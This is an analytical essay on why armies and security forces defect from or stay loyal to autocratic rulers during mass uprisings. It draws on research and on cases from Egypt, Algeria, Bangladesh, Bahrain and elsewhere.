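Most of what scholars know about crises and loyalty comes from regimes that fell or nearly fell. Such cases can show how often weakness preceded defection, but not how often weakness leads to defection, which is what a general or a protester wants to know. The two rates can be very different. Suppose that in 1,000 years of autocratic rule, counted country by country, the government misses a payday in 100. Soldiers defect in ten of those 100 years and in ten of the other 900. Half of the defections then occur in years with a missed payday, yet 90 percent of those years pass without a defection. A missed payday raises the yearly risk about ninefold, from 1.1 percent to 10 percent, but is a poor basis for predicting that a regime is about to collapse.

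Iran shows how studying only successful revolutions can mislead. Many books cover the revolution of 1979. Paul Salem of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that the recent unrest was the fifth major uprising since 2009, and none of the five has broken the security forces. Anyone who had studied only 1979 would have expected defections each time. Large datasets help to correct this bias because they include ordinary protests. A Good Authority analysis of more than 36,000 protest-day events from 1997 to 2015 found that regular armies responded to only a small portion of them but were quite likely to use violence once deployed.

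Surviving regimes also hide refusals. After a revolution, deserters give interviews and archives sometimes open, but a government that has won has reason to blame a refusal on cowardice or a mechanical fault, or to try the soldier in secret. Failed uprisings therefore probably involve more disobedience than the records show. If Javid Khales did refuse to fire, others may have refused in January without any rights group learning their names.

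## Armies with interests of their own

The Algerian generals who abandoned Bouteflika in 2019 kept their budget and their say over who would govern next. Many scholars of armies and revolutions think high commands usually want this. On this view, a general deciding whether to defend a ruler considers how each choice would affect the army. He cares about its budget and any factories, farms and contracts it controls. He wants its units to stay together, because a split army may end up fighting itself. He would also like the public to respect it, and he wants to avoid trial for what he did under the old government. Researchers call these corporate interests because officers share them as members of an institution.

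Generals can protect these interests either by shooting protesters or by abandoning the ruler, so the interests alone do little to predict which they will choose. Eva Bellin argues in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) that the choice depends partly on how the ruler organised the army before the crisis. Officers who owe their posts to kinship, sect or personal favour expect to fall with the ruler, while those who rose by merit in an army with its own identity can imagine serving someone else. Bellin adds that shooting at a large, peaceful crowd damages an army's discipline and prestige.

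Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) lists many factors that influence an army's response, including the generals' opinion of the regime and the chance of foreign intervention. He gives the most weight to the army's internal cohesion. Nepstad's *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) picks out two of ten factors, namely whether troops receive economic or political benefits from the regime and whether they think it is fragile. Even soldiers who get nothing from the regime seldom defect if they expect it to survive. They judge its chances partly by whether foreign governments back the opposition or send troops to help the ruler.

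Nepstad, Bellin and Barany differ most over an army that is well rewarded but has no family or sectarian tie to the ruler. Nepstad's first factor predicts loyalty. Under Bellin's approach, the generals could still abandon him, while Barany's approach starts with whether the units would hold together. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, calls the ruler's strategy in such cases power-sharing, and thinks these armies can either defend or abandon him. The money and influence go mostly to senior officers, so the soldiers who would have to do the shooting have much less to protect.

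A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why rewards may fail to buy loyalty. Suppose that the generals value their position at V if their troops obey an order to shoot and the ruler survives, and at −S if the troops refuse and the army splits. If they abandon the ruler, their position is worth W. Let q be the chance that the troops obey. The generals give the order only if

qV − (1 − q)S > W,

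which means that q must be greater than (W + S) / (V + S).

With V = 10, S = 10 and W = 2, the generals need to be more than 60 percent sure of their troops. If the ruler gives the army land and factories worth another 10, V rises to 20. If the generals would lose this wealth along with him, W stays at 2 and they need to be only 40 percent sure. But if they expect to keep it under the next government, W rises to 12 and they need to be 73 percent sure, so the gift makes them less willing to shoot. In a 2013 webinar for the ICNC, a centre that studies nonviolent conflict, Nepstad made the related point that patronage can contribute to a decision to withhold cooperation from the ruler who provides it.

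### Egypt, January and February 2011

Egypt's army could keep its wealth if a president fell. It ran businesses from pasta factories to construction firms, and every president since 1952 had been an officer.

Protests began on 25 January 2011. On 28 January, crowds fought the police for hours in Cairo and other cities, and by evening the police had withdrawn from the streets. Mubarak declared a curfew and sent in the army. Many protesters welcomed the soldiers, climbed on their tanks and chanted that the army and the people were one hand.

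On 31 January, the day before a planned march of a million people, an army spokesman said on state television that the people's demands were legitimate and that the army would not use force against them. This made the army's position common knowledge among protesters and officers, and any later order to shoot would have shown that the high command had lied. The next evening, Mubarak promised not to run for another term. On 2 February his supporters attacked the crowd in Tahrir Square, some on horses and camels, while most of the soldiers around the square stood by.

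The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met on 10 February without Mubarak, its commander-in-chief. It declared its support for the people's legitimate demands and said it would remain in session. In a speech that night, Mubarak handed powers to his vice-president, Omar Suleiman, but refused to resign. On 11 February Suleiman announced that Mubarak had stepped down and asked the council to run the country.

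### Three readings of the generals' choice

It is unclear whether the army ever refused an order to fire on Egyptians. It said that its officers had sworn to protect the people and would not shoot them. But Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, the defence minister who went on to lead the council, said later in 2011 that nobody had asked the army to fire on the people. He had reasons to say so, since Mubarak was on trial over the killings, but his denial makes a principled refusal hard to credit because he was the person best placed to claim one.

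A second reading is that the generals did not trust their conscripts to shoot. Conscripts made up most of the army, and they had spent two weeks among the protesters they would have had to kill. Near the end, a major named Ahmed Ali Shouman joined the crowd in Tahrir Square and claimed that 15 other officers had done the same. This reading is plausible but hard to test, because generals who expect disobedience will avoid giving the order that would reveal it. It is also compatible with corporate interest, because unreliable troops lower q in the calculation above, and a split in the army, which the generals fear, would be a loss to the institution.

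Others emphasise the officers' hostility to Mubarak's son Gamal, a former banker whom many Egyptians expected to succeed him. Gamal had no military career, and his allies were businessmen who favoured privatisation, which could have cost the army some of its companies. In a 2007 cable later released by WikiLeaks, the US embassy judged that the officers might obstruct his succession. This hostility is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Gamal had lost his ruling party post, and with it his chances of the presidency, by 5 February, six days before the generals removed his father. It may explain why they did not rush to save Mubarak, but their decision to push him out needs another explanation, perhaps the strikes that spread in the last week or the fear that an angry crowd would force soldiers at the palace to choose a side.

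### The same army in 2013

Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won the presidency in June 2012. A year later a movement called Tamarod ("rebel") brought enormous crowds into the streets against him. On 3 July 2013 the defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed him. Chenoweth's essay for openDemocracy cites indications that the army and the opposition had planned this together. According to the essay, senior officers had privately asked liberal opposition groups as early as February whether they would approve of a coup.

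Five days after the coup, soldiers and police fired on Morsi's supporters outside a Republican Guard building in Cairo and killed more than 50 people. On 14 August the police, with army support, broke up two large sit-ins. Human Rights Watch's *All According to Plan* (2014) documented at least 817 deaths at the one in Rabaa al-Adawiya Square.

These killings show that the army had no general principle against shooting Egyptians, as does an earlier case in October 2011, when soldiers drove armoured vehicles into a mostly Christian demonstration. Some officers may have believed more narrowly that an army should not fire on a crowd that seems to speak for the nation, and that this protected the 2011 protesters against Mubarak but not the Brotherhood. Nobody has shown that they reasoned this way at the time.

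The killings are weaker evidence about the conscripts. They show that some soldiers would shoot at some crowds, but a conscript who would have refused to fire on the mixed crowd of 2011 might have fired on Islamists whom state television called terrorists, and police carried out most of the worst killing in August.

The third reading, if limited to Gamal, cannot explain 2013, when he no longer mattered. A broader version, that the generals removed whichever president endangered their position, fits both 2011 and 2013. Grewal explains the repression of 2013 partly by threats to the army's interests. But the constitution that Morsi's allies wrote in 2012 protected those interests by reserving the defence ministry for an officer and keeping the military budget away from ordinary parliamentary control. Morsi forced Tantawi into retirement but left the army's privileges largely alone. The generals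 may have feared what he would do later, or feared disorder. However, if any danger an officer might imagine counts as a threat to the army's interests, the theory can explain every decision after the fact.

Some scholars credit pressure from Washington, which gave Egypt's army $1.3 billion a year, with discouraging repression in 2011. American officials urged restraint again in the summer of 2013, but the generals ignored them. By then, three Gulf monarchies had promised Egypt $12 billion.

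### Asking Algerian soldiers

Surveying soldiers while the protests were still going on would give better evidence. Grewal did this in Algeria, where in-person interviewers would have risked arrest. He bought Facebook advertisements inviting Algerians to take an academic survey about politics, and aimed some at users Facebook had classed as interested in the military. Between April 2019 and February 2020, 18,744 people took part, and 3,993 of them reported military experience.

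Anyone could have claimed military service, so Grewal asked respondents whether a sergeant or a corporal ranks higher. Over 72 percent of those who claimed service answered correctly, compared with 37 percent of civilians. He removed those who claimed service but answered incorrectly, didn't give their own rank or had implausible histories, such as officers who said they were conscripts. This left 2,235 people: 680 soldiers, 1,073 non-commissioned officers, 412 junior officers and 70 officers from major to colonel. About a third were still serving.

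Grewal asked respondents whether the military would agree or refuse if its personnel were ordered to repress the protesters. He found that 73.5 percent thought it would refuse and 10.5 percent thought it would agree. He asked about "the military" partly because the question was safer to answer and partly because soldiers' behaviour depends on what they expect of one another, as in the coordination games described earlier.

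*Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec 2019), which uses an earlier cut of the data covering 1,727 serving and former personnel, shows a gap between ranks. Soldiers and junior officers supported the protests almost as strongly as the protesters did, at roughly 80 to 90 percent, while senior officers were 20 to 30 points lower. About 83 percent of senior officers approved of Bouteflika's resignation, but only 58 percent wanted a complete change of the political system, compared with 82 percent of protesters. This fits the corporate view, since senior officers had the most to lose from a change of system. But the 58 percent figure comes from only 90 officers, so it could easily be wrong by ten points even if the sample were random.

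Grewal also ran an experiment. Before the question about repression, he showed randomly chosen groups of about 330 people one of four short reminders and showed a control group nothing.

| Reminder | Effect on expecting the army to show restraint |
|---|---|
| Protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers | About 10 points higher among conscripts, about 8 lower among volunteers |
| Opposition call for democratic control of the armed forces | Lower among officers, no clear change among soldiers |
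| Russia, the army's main arms supplier, supports the regime | About 7 points lower |
| The United Nations supports the protests | None |

The second row is the most direct evidence here that corporate interests matter. The reminder affected the people whose power civilian control would reduce, and because Grewal assigned it at random, the officers' earlier opinions cannot easily explain the difference. But the experiment measured how a sentence of text changed a survey answer, which is very different from measuring how officers respond to an order in the street.

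Other results are correlations. Respondents who saw the protests as completely nonviolent were about 10 points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the difference was about 35 points. But 85 percent of all respondents saw the protests that way, so if the 70 senior officers resembled the rest, the larger figure comes from comparing about 60 officers with about ten. Respondents who opposed the army's 1992 coup, which began a civil war that killed more than 200,000 people, were also somewhat less likely to expect repression. This link appeared only among those old enough to remember the war. Grewal concludes that armies learn from how their last crackdown turned out.

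The sample leaves out anyone without internet access, and Grewal does not claim that it represents the army. The survey's timing limits it more seriously as evidence about defection. It opened on 1 April 2019, six days after the army chief first called for Bouteflika's removal and one day before Bouteflika resigned, so nearly everyone answered after the army had abandoned him. The survey is good evidence about why the army did not attack the protests that continued for another year, but only indirect evidence about why it abandoned the president.

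### Bangladesh, August 2024

In Bangladesh, the high command heard lower-ranking officers' doubts before it acted. Sheikh Hasina had governed for 15 years when students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota for government jobs. Police and paramilitary forces shot at them, and on 20 July Hasina imposed a curfew and deployed the army. The UN human rights office's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died.

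Serving officers told UN investigators that many junior and mid-level officers were reluctant to shoot from the start. One commander told his subordinates to fire only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold back. On 3 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, called officers to a meeting to explain the difficult position Hasina had put him in. Several stood up and said they did not want to shoot at their compatriots.

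At least 91 people died in clashes the next day. That evening Waker met his generals online, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a new curfew, according to two serving officers quoted in Reuters' *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*. An Indian official said that Waker then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. On 5 August a huge march entered Dhaka, the soldiers mostly let it pass, and Hasina fled to India. The army did not keep her in power even though Waker was related to her by marriage.

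This is a clearer loyalty shift than Tunisia's, though the army also took part in the repression. Soldiers fired on crowds in two parts of Dhaka on 20 July. On the morning of 5 August, hours after the generals' decision, soldiers near a shopping centre shot a man in the head while firing on a crowd that witnesses described as peaceful. OHCHR also found that army units had shielded police who were killing protesters, and former senior officials testified that the army had helped to plan how to stop the march. If that testimony is accurate, the army shirked as an institution, because its commanders agreed to a plan and then largely failed to carry out their part.

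Bangladesh's army has an unusual corporate interest in UN peacekeeping. It sends thousands of soldiers on missions, where they earn far more than at home, but the UN excludes anyone it reasonably believes has violated human rights. UN officials reminded the authorities of this during the protests, which reportedly made officers more reluctant to order soldiers to fire. Unlike a general's share in a construction firm, peacekeeping pay reaches captains and privates, so even ranks with few other privileges had a reason to hold back.

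The protests were also partly violent. The police reported that 44 officers died between 1 July and 15 August, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025). Grewal expects violence by protesters to help commanders justify repression, but it did not overcome the army officers' reluctance. However, most of what we know about that reluctance comes from people who spoke after Hasina had begun to lose or had already gone, when it was useful for officers to have been reluctant. The army gave the UN neither the meetings nor the written information it requested.

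### When the generals take over

If generals abandon rulers to protect the army, a coup during an uprising should replace the ruler and leave much else in place. *Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht 2019) tested this on 77 mass uprisings against autocratic governments since 1945. To be included, an uprising had to be large, involve more than one social group, and last at least a week unless the ruler resigned or crushed it sooner. Armies attempted coups during 22 of the uprisings, and all 22 coups succeeded.

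Koehler and Albrecht use the term "rollback coup" for a coup in which senior officers remove a ruler during an uprising to keep the regime from falling. In ordinary times, a junior officer with a few loyal companies may take a ruler by surprise. During an uprising, senior officers have the advantage because they are already meeting daily to manage the crisis and know more about the mood of the whole army. They also have more to lose from a revolution, so they act before one can succeed. Statistical models linked these coups to continued instability and illiberal politics afterward.

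The finding depends partly on which events count as coups. Koehler and Albrecht include Romania in 1989 and Mali in 1991, which held elections within about a year. Croissant and colleagues code Romania as a loyalty shift and Mali as repression. At least one other statistical study finds nearly the opposite, that coups during popular mobilisation tend to lead towards democracy. Researchers can get a more hopeful answer from many of the same countries if they include smaller protests or measure a modest political opening instead of lasting democracy.

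Recent African cases mostly support the gloomier view. In Zimbabwe in 2017, the army deposed Robert Mugabe. When he refused to accept this, the army called for a mass march that made the coup look like a popular uprising, and his former deputy took over. *The Military and Mass Protests in Africa* (Harkness, Ghanem and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with Gambia, where President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in 2016 and refused to leave. His army announced that it would not fight the West African force at the border, but it did not take power, and the elected president took office. The paper also identified a fragile chance of democracy in Sudan, where civilians had won a share of power after the generals removed Bashir. In October 2021, five months after the paper appeared, the generals seized full control. In April 2023 the army went to war with its partner in that coup, the Rapid Support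 Forces, a paramilitary body that Bashir had built up partly to protect himself from the army.

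## Parallel forces, hand-picked officers and conscripts

Rulers usually decide long before an uprising how many rival forces to keep, whom to put in command and where to find recruits, and they have little time to change any of this once a crisis begins. Omar al-Bashir, for example, set up the Rapid Support Forces in 2013, six years before crowds surrounded his army's headquarters.

### Dividing the forces

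Rulers counterbalance the army with parallel forces to prevent coups, but this can also make soldiers more likely to abandon them in an uprising. Regular soldiers may resent a presidential guard with better pay and newer weapons, and separate chains of command make it harder to notice which units are wavering. Dahl concludes in *Military Defection* (2016) that security forces are more likely to defect from rulers who have used a broad set of coup-proofing measures.

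Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better?*, looked only at how divided the ruler's forces were in nonviolent uprisings between 1975 and 2006. Defection was least likely where the ruler had about two effective armed organisations, and more likely where his forces were either barely or highly divided. The effective number takes into account the size of each organisation. The usual method divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares of personnel, so two equal forces count as 2, while a pair split 90 to 10 counts as only about 1.2. Lutscher argues that counterbalancing works less well as the number of effective forces grows, because they face a collective action problem. For example, if five commanders could stop a mutiny, each may leave the fighting to the other four.

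Governments also divide their forces for reasons unrelated to coups. India keeps heavy conventional forces because of Pakistan and lighter ones to fight insurgents. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls this "differentiation" and argues that it should reduce defection, since soldiers with suitable training and equipment expect to win. India had some of the most divided security forces in the world in the 1990s and faced several armed campaigns, but none of its forces defected.

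Dworschak tested the argument on 928 campaign-years, from 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. The outcome was whether part of the security forces openly sided with the opposition that year. He measured division as

2√j + Σs²,

where j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each one's share of personnel. A single force scores 3, two equal forces score 3.33 and a pair split 90 to 10 scores 3.65. The uneven pair scores higher because a small force beside a large one is more likely to be a specialist unit than a counterweight.

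The index does not show why a government divided its forces. Dworschak therefore let the effect of division vary with a country's coup risk, which he took from another index based on recent coups, the regime's legitimacy and the strength of civil society. The top row below gives his own predictions. The other two rows are calculated from his published coefficients, with all other variables held at their medians.

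| Coup risk | Chance of defection, single force (3) | Chance of defection, moderately divided forces (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the lowest in the data (−4) | 76% | 14% |
| Median (−0.32) | 42% | 16% |
| Near the highest (7) | 3% | 21% |

Dividing the security forces is associated with less defection at median coup risk but more at high coup risk, and the latter fits the earlier work by Dahl and Lutscher that Dworschak replicated. The direction changes only when coup risk reaches about 2.6, so dividing the forces appears to protect against defection in a typical country in these data. Lutscher's left-hand slope also suggests that a single undivided force is a risk, so Lutscher and Dworschak disagree less than they first appear to.

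The exact percentages are not very reliable. The 76 percent figure comes from the extreme end of the data, and forces defected in only 22 percent of the campaign-years with a recorded outcome. The outcome was missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years. Dworschak used a statistical model to estimate it, but got similar results without those estimates. Dropping India weakened the effect slightly. The direction of the effect is better supported. Dworschak estimates a 98 percent probability that division reduces defection when coup risk is low, and an 83 percent probability that it increases defection when coup risk is high.

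Coup risk may not reveal a ruler's motives. Dworschak cites work by the political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth showing that rulers counterbalance less when a coup is more likely, possibly because creating a rival force may provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. If so, many of the divided forces in high-risk countries may date from calmer years, and the comparison is weaker evidence of rulers' intentions than Dworschak hopes.

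His main illustration is also doubtful. He contrasts the well-funded Tunisian army that suppressed unrest in 1978 and 1984 with the neglected one that he thinks abandoned Ben Ali in 2011. But Wolf found no evidence that it did, and the men who seized the Trabelsis at the airport belonged to a specialised police brigade with the kind of training that is supposed to keep soldiers loyal.

### Choosing officers for loyalty

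A ruler can appoint the most competent commanders or the ones he trusts most, such as his relatives. Competent commanders are more likely to defeat an uprising but also more likely to overthrow him. Paine points out that an army can also be disloyal by letting an uprising win, and competent officers have more reason to do so because they have better prospects under the next government. A serious threat from outside the regime is therefore not necessarily a reason to choose competence over trust.

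Suppose, for illustration, that a competent army has a 20 percent chance of staging a coup and a 90 percent chance of defeating an uprising if it fights. A hand-picked army has a 5 percent chance of staging a coup but only a 60 percent chance of defeating an uprising. If an army that didn't stage a coup always fought, a ruler facing an uprising would survive with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, with the competent army and 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 percent, with the hand-picked one.

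If the opposition is moderate and would keep the army intact, the competent army stands aside half the time and the hand-picked army 10 percent of the time. The ruler's chances fall to 36 percent with competent officers and 51 percent with hand-picked ones, so he should choose the hand-picked officers. If the opposition is radical enough to destroy the officer corps, the competent army also stands aside only 10 percent of the time, and the ruler's chances with it rise to 65 percent. He should then choose competent officers again, because they need to win as much as he does.

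The hand-picked army is more likely to win against unarmed crowds than against armed opponents. Chin and colleagues argue that shooting demonstrators depends more on soldiers' loyalty than on their skill. They quote a former mercenary from a unit under one of Gaddafi's sons, who said crowds in Tripoli ran once his unit had killed "three or four in the front". If the hand-picked army in the example beats protesters 85 percent of the time instead of 60, the ruler's chances with it rise to 73 percent, better than with competent officers even against radicals. A ruler who mainly fears demonstrations therefore has good reason to promote relatives, although this leaves him weaker against rebels or a foreign army.

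To test this kind of reasoning, Chin and colleagues measured how far each dictator between 1946 and 2010 had personalised his security forces. They used five signs:

- a paramilitary force loyal to him personally
- direct control of the security services
- a free hand in senior military appointments
- promotion of officers for loyalty
- purges of officers for disloyalty

A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a drop of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major nonviolent uprising, which averaged 3.8 percent. This large effect held up across many checks.

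When uprisings began, more personalised forces repressed them more harshly. Chin and colleagues compared repression at the start of 181 uprisings with its level in the three years before, so the result does not just reflect governments that were already brutal. The difference was largest in the first year and had roughly disappeared by the fifth. Personalised forces were also associated with fewer transitions to democracy. Estimates of that effect range from just under 1 to 2.3 percentage points a year. Because the average chance of a transition was only about 2 percent, the direction of the effect is more believable than the larger estimates of its size.

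Belarus fits the pattern. Alexander Lukashenko, in power since 1994, had put loyalists in charge of the security services, and his eldest son sat on the national Security Council. After mass protests began in 2020, the authorities arrested at least 30,000 people, and the security services showed no sign of wavering.

But Chin and colleagues also found that personalisation makes defection more likely once a protest has begun. This is compatible with the finding on repression because a ruler seldom favours everyone. He gives the good posts to some officers and passes over the rest, who have less to lose if he falls. The same uprising can therefore involve both harsher repression by favoured units and more defection, as neglected units look for a deal with the opposition. The result may also partly reflect which uprisings happen. People who expect gunfire mostly stay at home, and those who protest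 anyway may have heard that some troops are unhappy.

The ruler's methods may also affect whether disloyal officers take power or join the opposition. Neu (2021) studied civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011 and found that personal control of the security forces made defection more likely than a coup. Officers whom the ruler has passed over have a grievance, but they are too divided and too closely watched by his trusted agencies to seize power. In Benin, President Mathieu Kérékou filled old and new forces with loyalists, and in 1990 the army supported a national conference that stripped him of much of his power. Coups were more likely where a ruler had come to power with the army's help and then shifted his base of support to a civilian party. Mali's Moussa Traoré had done this, and his officers overthrew him in 1991.

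A parallel force protects a ruler only if its leaders expect to do worse without him. Bashir had created such a force in Sudan, but its commander joined the generals who deposed him in 2019.

### Bahrain, February and March 2011

Bahrain's ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni, while most citizens are Shia. The government had largely kept Shia out of the army and the riot police. It recruited Sunnis from Bahrain, Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen, and rewarded many of the foreign recruits with citizenship. Members of the ruling family held senior commands, including command of the army.

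Protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, Bahrain's capital, in mid-February 2011. Before dawn on 17 February, riot police cleared it and killed four people. The next day soldiers fired on a crowd heading back there and fatally wounded a man. On 19 February the crown prince ordered the troops to withdraw, and the protesters returned. By many estimates, a march three days later drew more than 100,000 people, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens.

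On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered Bahrain to support the government. Two days later Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout again. A policeman, Ali al-Ghanmi, had publicly joined the protesters there and later went to prison, but no unit changed sides. A commission of inquiry that the king appointed counted 35 deaths by mid-April, five of them among the security forces.

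Few governments have faced a larger crowd relative to their population than Bahrain's did in 2011, yet its security forces obeyed orders. They had already shot at protesters in February, before the Saudi intervention, and they left the Pearl Roundabout on 19 February on orders, so the intervention alone does not explain their obedience. They may, however, have expected Saudi help from the beginning.

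It is harder to say which feature of the forces mattered most. A recruit from Pakistan had no relatives among the protesters, and he had reason to worry about his job and his new citizenship because the opposition objected to the naturalisation of foreign recruits. A Bahraini Sunni might well have had Shia neighbours in the crowd, but could still fear what a government of the Shia majority would do. Both obeyed, so the effects of foreign birth, sect and command by the ruler's relatives cannot be separated in Bahrain's case. The recruitment policy also helped to cause the unrest, since exclusion from the security forces was one of the protesters' grievances. The inquiry recommended recruiting from all the country's communities.

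### Will conscripts fire on their own people?

Most rulers cannot recruit soldiers abroad, so they rely on their own young men. Khomeini expected the shah's conscripts to hesitate because the strikers were their brothers, and after the Arab uprisings many scholars thought conscript armies were more likely to abandon a regime. The political scientist Max Margulies tested a version of this idea in the study mentioned earlier, which covered more than 36,000 protest days. According to the summary he and Emily Stranger wrote for Good Authority, conscript and volunteer armies that responded to protests did not differ in their use of violence.

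Conscript armies were also more likely to deploy. Suppose a volunteer army responds to 50 of 1,000 protests and a conscript army to 100, and each uses violence in 60 percent of its responses. The conscript army would then use violence at 60 protests and the volunteer army at 30, although the risk is the same once soldiers arrive.

Margulies and Stranger point out that conscription rarely produces an army that resembles the population. Governments may exempt groups they distrust, and richer families can often find or buy a way out, as in Iran. Rulers can also leave the worst work to guards and militias. Armies that took in a larger share of the population showed somewhat more restraint, but the evidence was weak, and Margulies and Stranger think this is more because small, exclusive armies are violent than because broad ones are gentle.

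There is still some evidence that conscripts think differently from volunteers. In Grewal's Algerian experiment, conscripts expected more restraint from the army after being reminded of the protesters' chant about brotherhood, while volunteers expected less. But conscripts can sympathise with a crowd and still obey orders, and the experiment measured what people who had served expected of the army, whereas Margulies counted what armies did.

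The two results also concern different situations. Croissant and colleagues found only 40 endgames in almost 70 years, so nearly all of Margulies's 36,000 protest days must have been more ordinary events. Conscripts might obey at hundreds of local demonstrations and refuse on the one day when the regime's survival depends on them, and that refusal would barely change the average. The crowds may also differ. Good Authority mentions research suggesting that people are influenced by the belief that conscripts will not shoot. If this makes protesters bolder, conscripts face more determined crowds and could be showing some restraint even when they are violent as often as other soldiers.

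Even so, conscripts sometimes fire on their own people. Egypt's conscript army fired on a mostly Christian demonstration eight months after Mubarak fell. Volunteers can also refuse to defend a ruler, as Bangladesh's volunteer army did when it refused to save Sheikh Hasina. Commanders can also choose which conscripts to send. The Chinese army had many conscripts in 1989, and the troops it brought to Beijing from remote regions were less likely to know anyone in the square.

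## Shared fate: why some insiders stay to the end

Bahrain's foreign-born policemen might have lost their jobs and citizenship under a new government even if they had joined the protesters. Shared fate is this expectation of suffering with a ruler if his regime falls, even after defecting. It gives people like these policemen a reason to stay with him whether or not they like him.

A bodyguard might also stay with a failing president because the president once paid for his daughter's operation, because he believes in the president's cause, or because the secret police would kill him for leaving. If the opposition offered him a pardon he fully trusted, he would leave if only shared fate had kept him there, but he would stay if he was grateful, believed in the cause or feared the secret police. If the secret police disappeared instead, a man who feared only them would leave, but one who feared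 the next government would be no safer. Most insiders probably have several of these motives at once.

### The gap between defectors and loyalists

In the coordination game described earlier, the regime falls when the share of officers who must defect to topple it is below (b + d) / (b + c + d). Here b is a successful defector's reward, c is a failed defector's punishment, and d is a loyalist's loss if the regime falls. The sum b + d is how much better off a defector can expect to be than a loyalist after the fall.

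Suppose d = 5 and c = 8. If the opposition would reward defectors, so that b = 2, the gap is 7 and the cutoff is 7/15, or about 47 percent. If it would punish defectors almost as harshly as loyalists, so that b = −4, the gap shrinks to 1 and the cutoff drops to 1/9, or about 11 percent. The regime then falls only if defections by less than that share of its officers would topple it.

A disaster that would strike every officer equally does not change the cutoff, and neither does a shared hatred of the ruler. Officers who fear such a disaster strongly want the regime to survive, but each would prefer that someone else do the dangerous part. If an officer counts the risk of dying at his post as a loss of 3, the cutoff rises from 11 to 44 percent. If instead nobody is left to catch deserters and c falls from 8 to 1, the cutoff rises from 11 to 50 percent. Shared fate should therefore be most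 effective at keeping officers at their posts when obeying is fairly safe and the ruler can still punish those who leave.

### Guilt, birth and secrets

An officer who has commanded a massacre can expect his victims' families and a new government's prosecutors to look for him, even if he changes sides before the end. Before the shooting starts, however, fear of prosecution can lead soldiers and security officials to resist orders to repress, as Levitsky and Way (2022) point out in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*. A ruler may therefore find the first massacre the hardest to order. In Iran, the forces that killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 had this extra reason to stay with the regime when the bombing began a few weeks later, though nobody has shown that this was why they stayed.

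Other insiders are in danger because of the group they were born into. McLauchlin (2010), in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion*, compares two ways of keeping an army loyal, using rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran. If a ruler relies on individual rewards, his officers must keep judging whether he will last. A rebellion can make them expect his fall, and their defections can then bring it about. If he favours one ethnic group, he treats soldiers as loyal or disloyal according to their identity, which gives them strong reasons to behave that way. When the excluded group rebels, its own members in the army may defect, but soldiers from the favoured group should stay loyal. An officer from the ruler's sect still belongs to it after he resigns, and if he joins the rebels late, they may take him for a spy.

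Compromising information can have a similar effect. A general who has taken bribes may worry that the intelligence service has a file on him. The file gives him a shared fate with the ruler only if the next government would read it. If the spy chief is the only one who can use it, the general has a reason to fear the spy chief and might welcome the file's destruction. There is little evidence of how often this keeps insiders loyal, since successful blackmail leaves few traces.

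### Regimes born in revolutionary war

Fighting a revolution together can produce loyalty that lasts for decades. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) examined all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those established through violent social revolution were especially durable. By Levitsky and Way's count, 20 of 355 autocracies since 1900 began this way, including those in Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. Of these, 71 percent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others. The link remained after controlling for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime.

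Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the enemies revolutionaries make. A new government that seizes property or attacks religious institutions usually provokes a violent reaction, and civil or foreign wars followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. If the regime survives, its leaders emerge with a siege mentality and a sense of "linked fate", and they treat defection as treason. They also have a new army whose commanders are party comrades. After Lenin became incapacitated, Leon Trotsky pledged loyalty to the ruling triumvirate that had excluded him, even though he despised Stalin and might have succeeded in opposing it.

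Parties held together mainly by jobs and money have done worse in a crisis. *Beyond Patronage* (Levitsky and Way 2010) compares four African ruling parties that faced economic crises and strong oppositions after the Cold War. Those in Kenya and Zambia had come to power without a serious armed struggle, and large numbers of their politicians defected. "Only a stupid fly … follows a dead body to the grave," said one who left Zambia's ruling party. The parties in Mozambique and Zimbabwe had fought their way to power, and they stayed largely intact.

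Some of this loyalty has causes other than shared fate. People who fought together in the bush may stay because of friendship or belief, and would refuse a pardon for the same reasons. Revolutionary wars also destroy rival parties, landowners and churches, so a minister who wants to defect may have nobody to join. A shared victory does not always produce obedience. *Insurgent armies*, an MIT thesis, starts from the observation that some movements win civil wars and then fail to control their own commanders.

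Levitsky and Way's measure of cohesion is also circular. They define a cohesive elite as one whose senior members rarely defect, even in a crisis, so cohesion in this sense cannot explain why nobody defected. The link between violent origins and survival avoids this problem, since researchers can establish how a regime began without knowing how it ended. But nobody has measured the step between origins and survival, which is what insiders thought would happen to them if they left.

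Levitsky and Way expect the effect to fade as the founding generation dies. They argue that the Soviet leaders of the late 1980s were unwilling to use the repression that might have saved their system. Iran fits this idea less easily, because its regime was almost 47 years old when its forces shot protesters in January 2026, though a man who was 20 when the war with Iraq ended in 1988 was still in his late fifties. Loyal insiders can't always save a regime. Cohesive ruling parties in Nicaragua and Guyana lost power in the early 1990s with almost no defections at the top.

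### Eleven days in Syria

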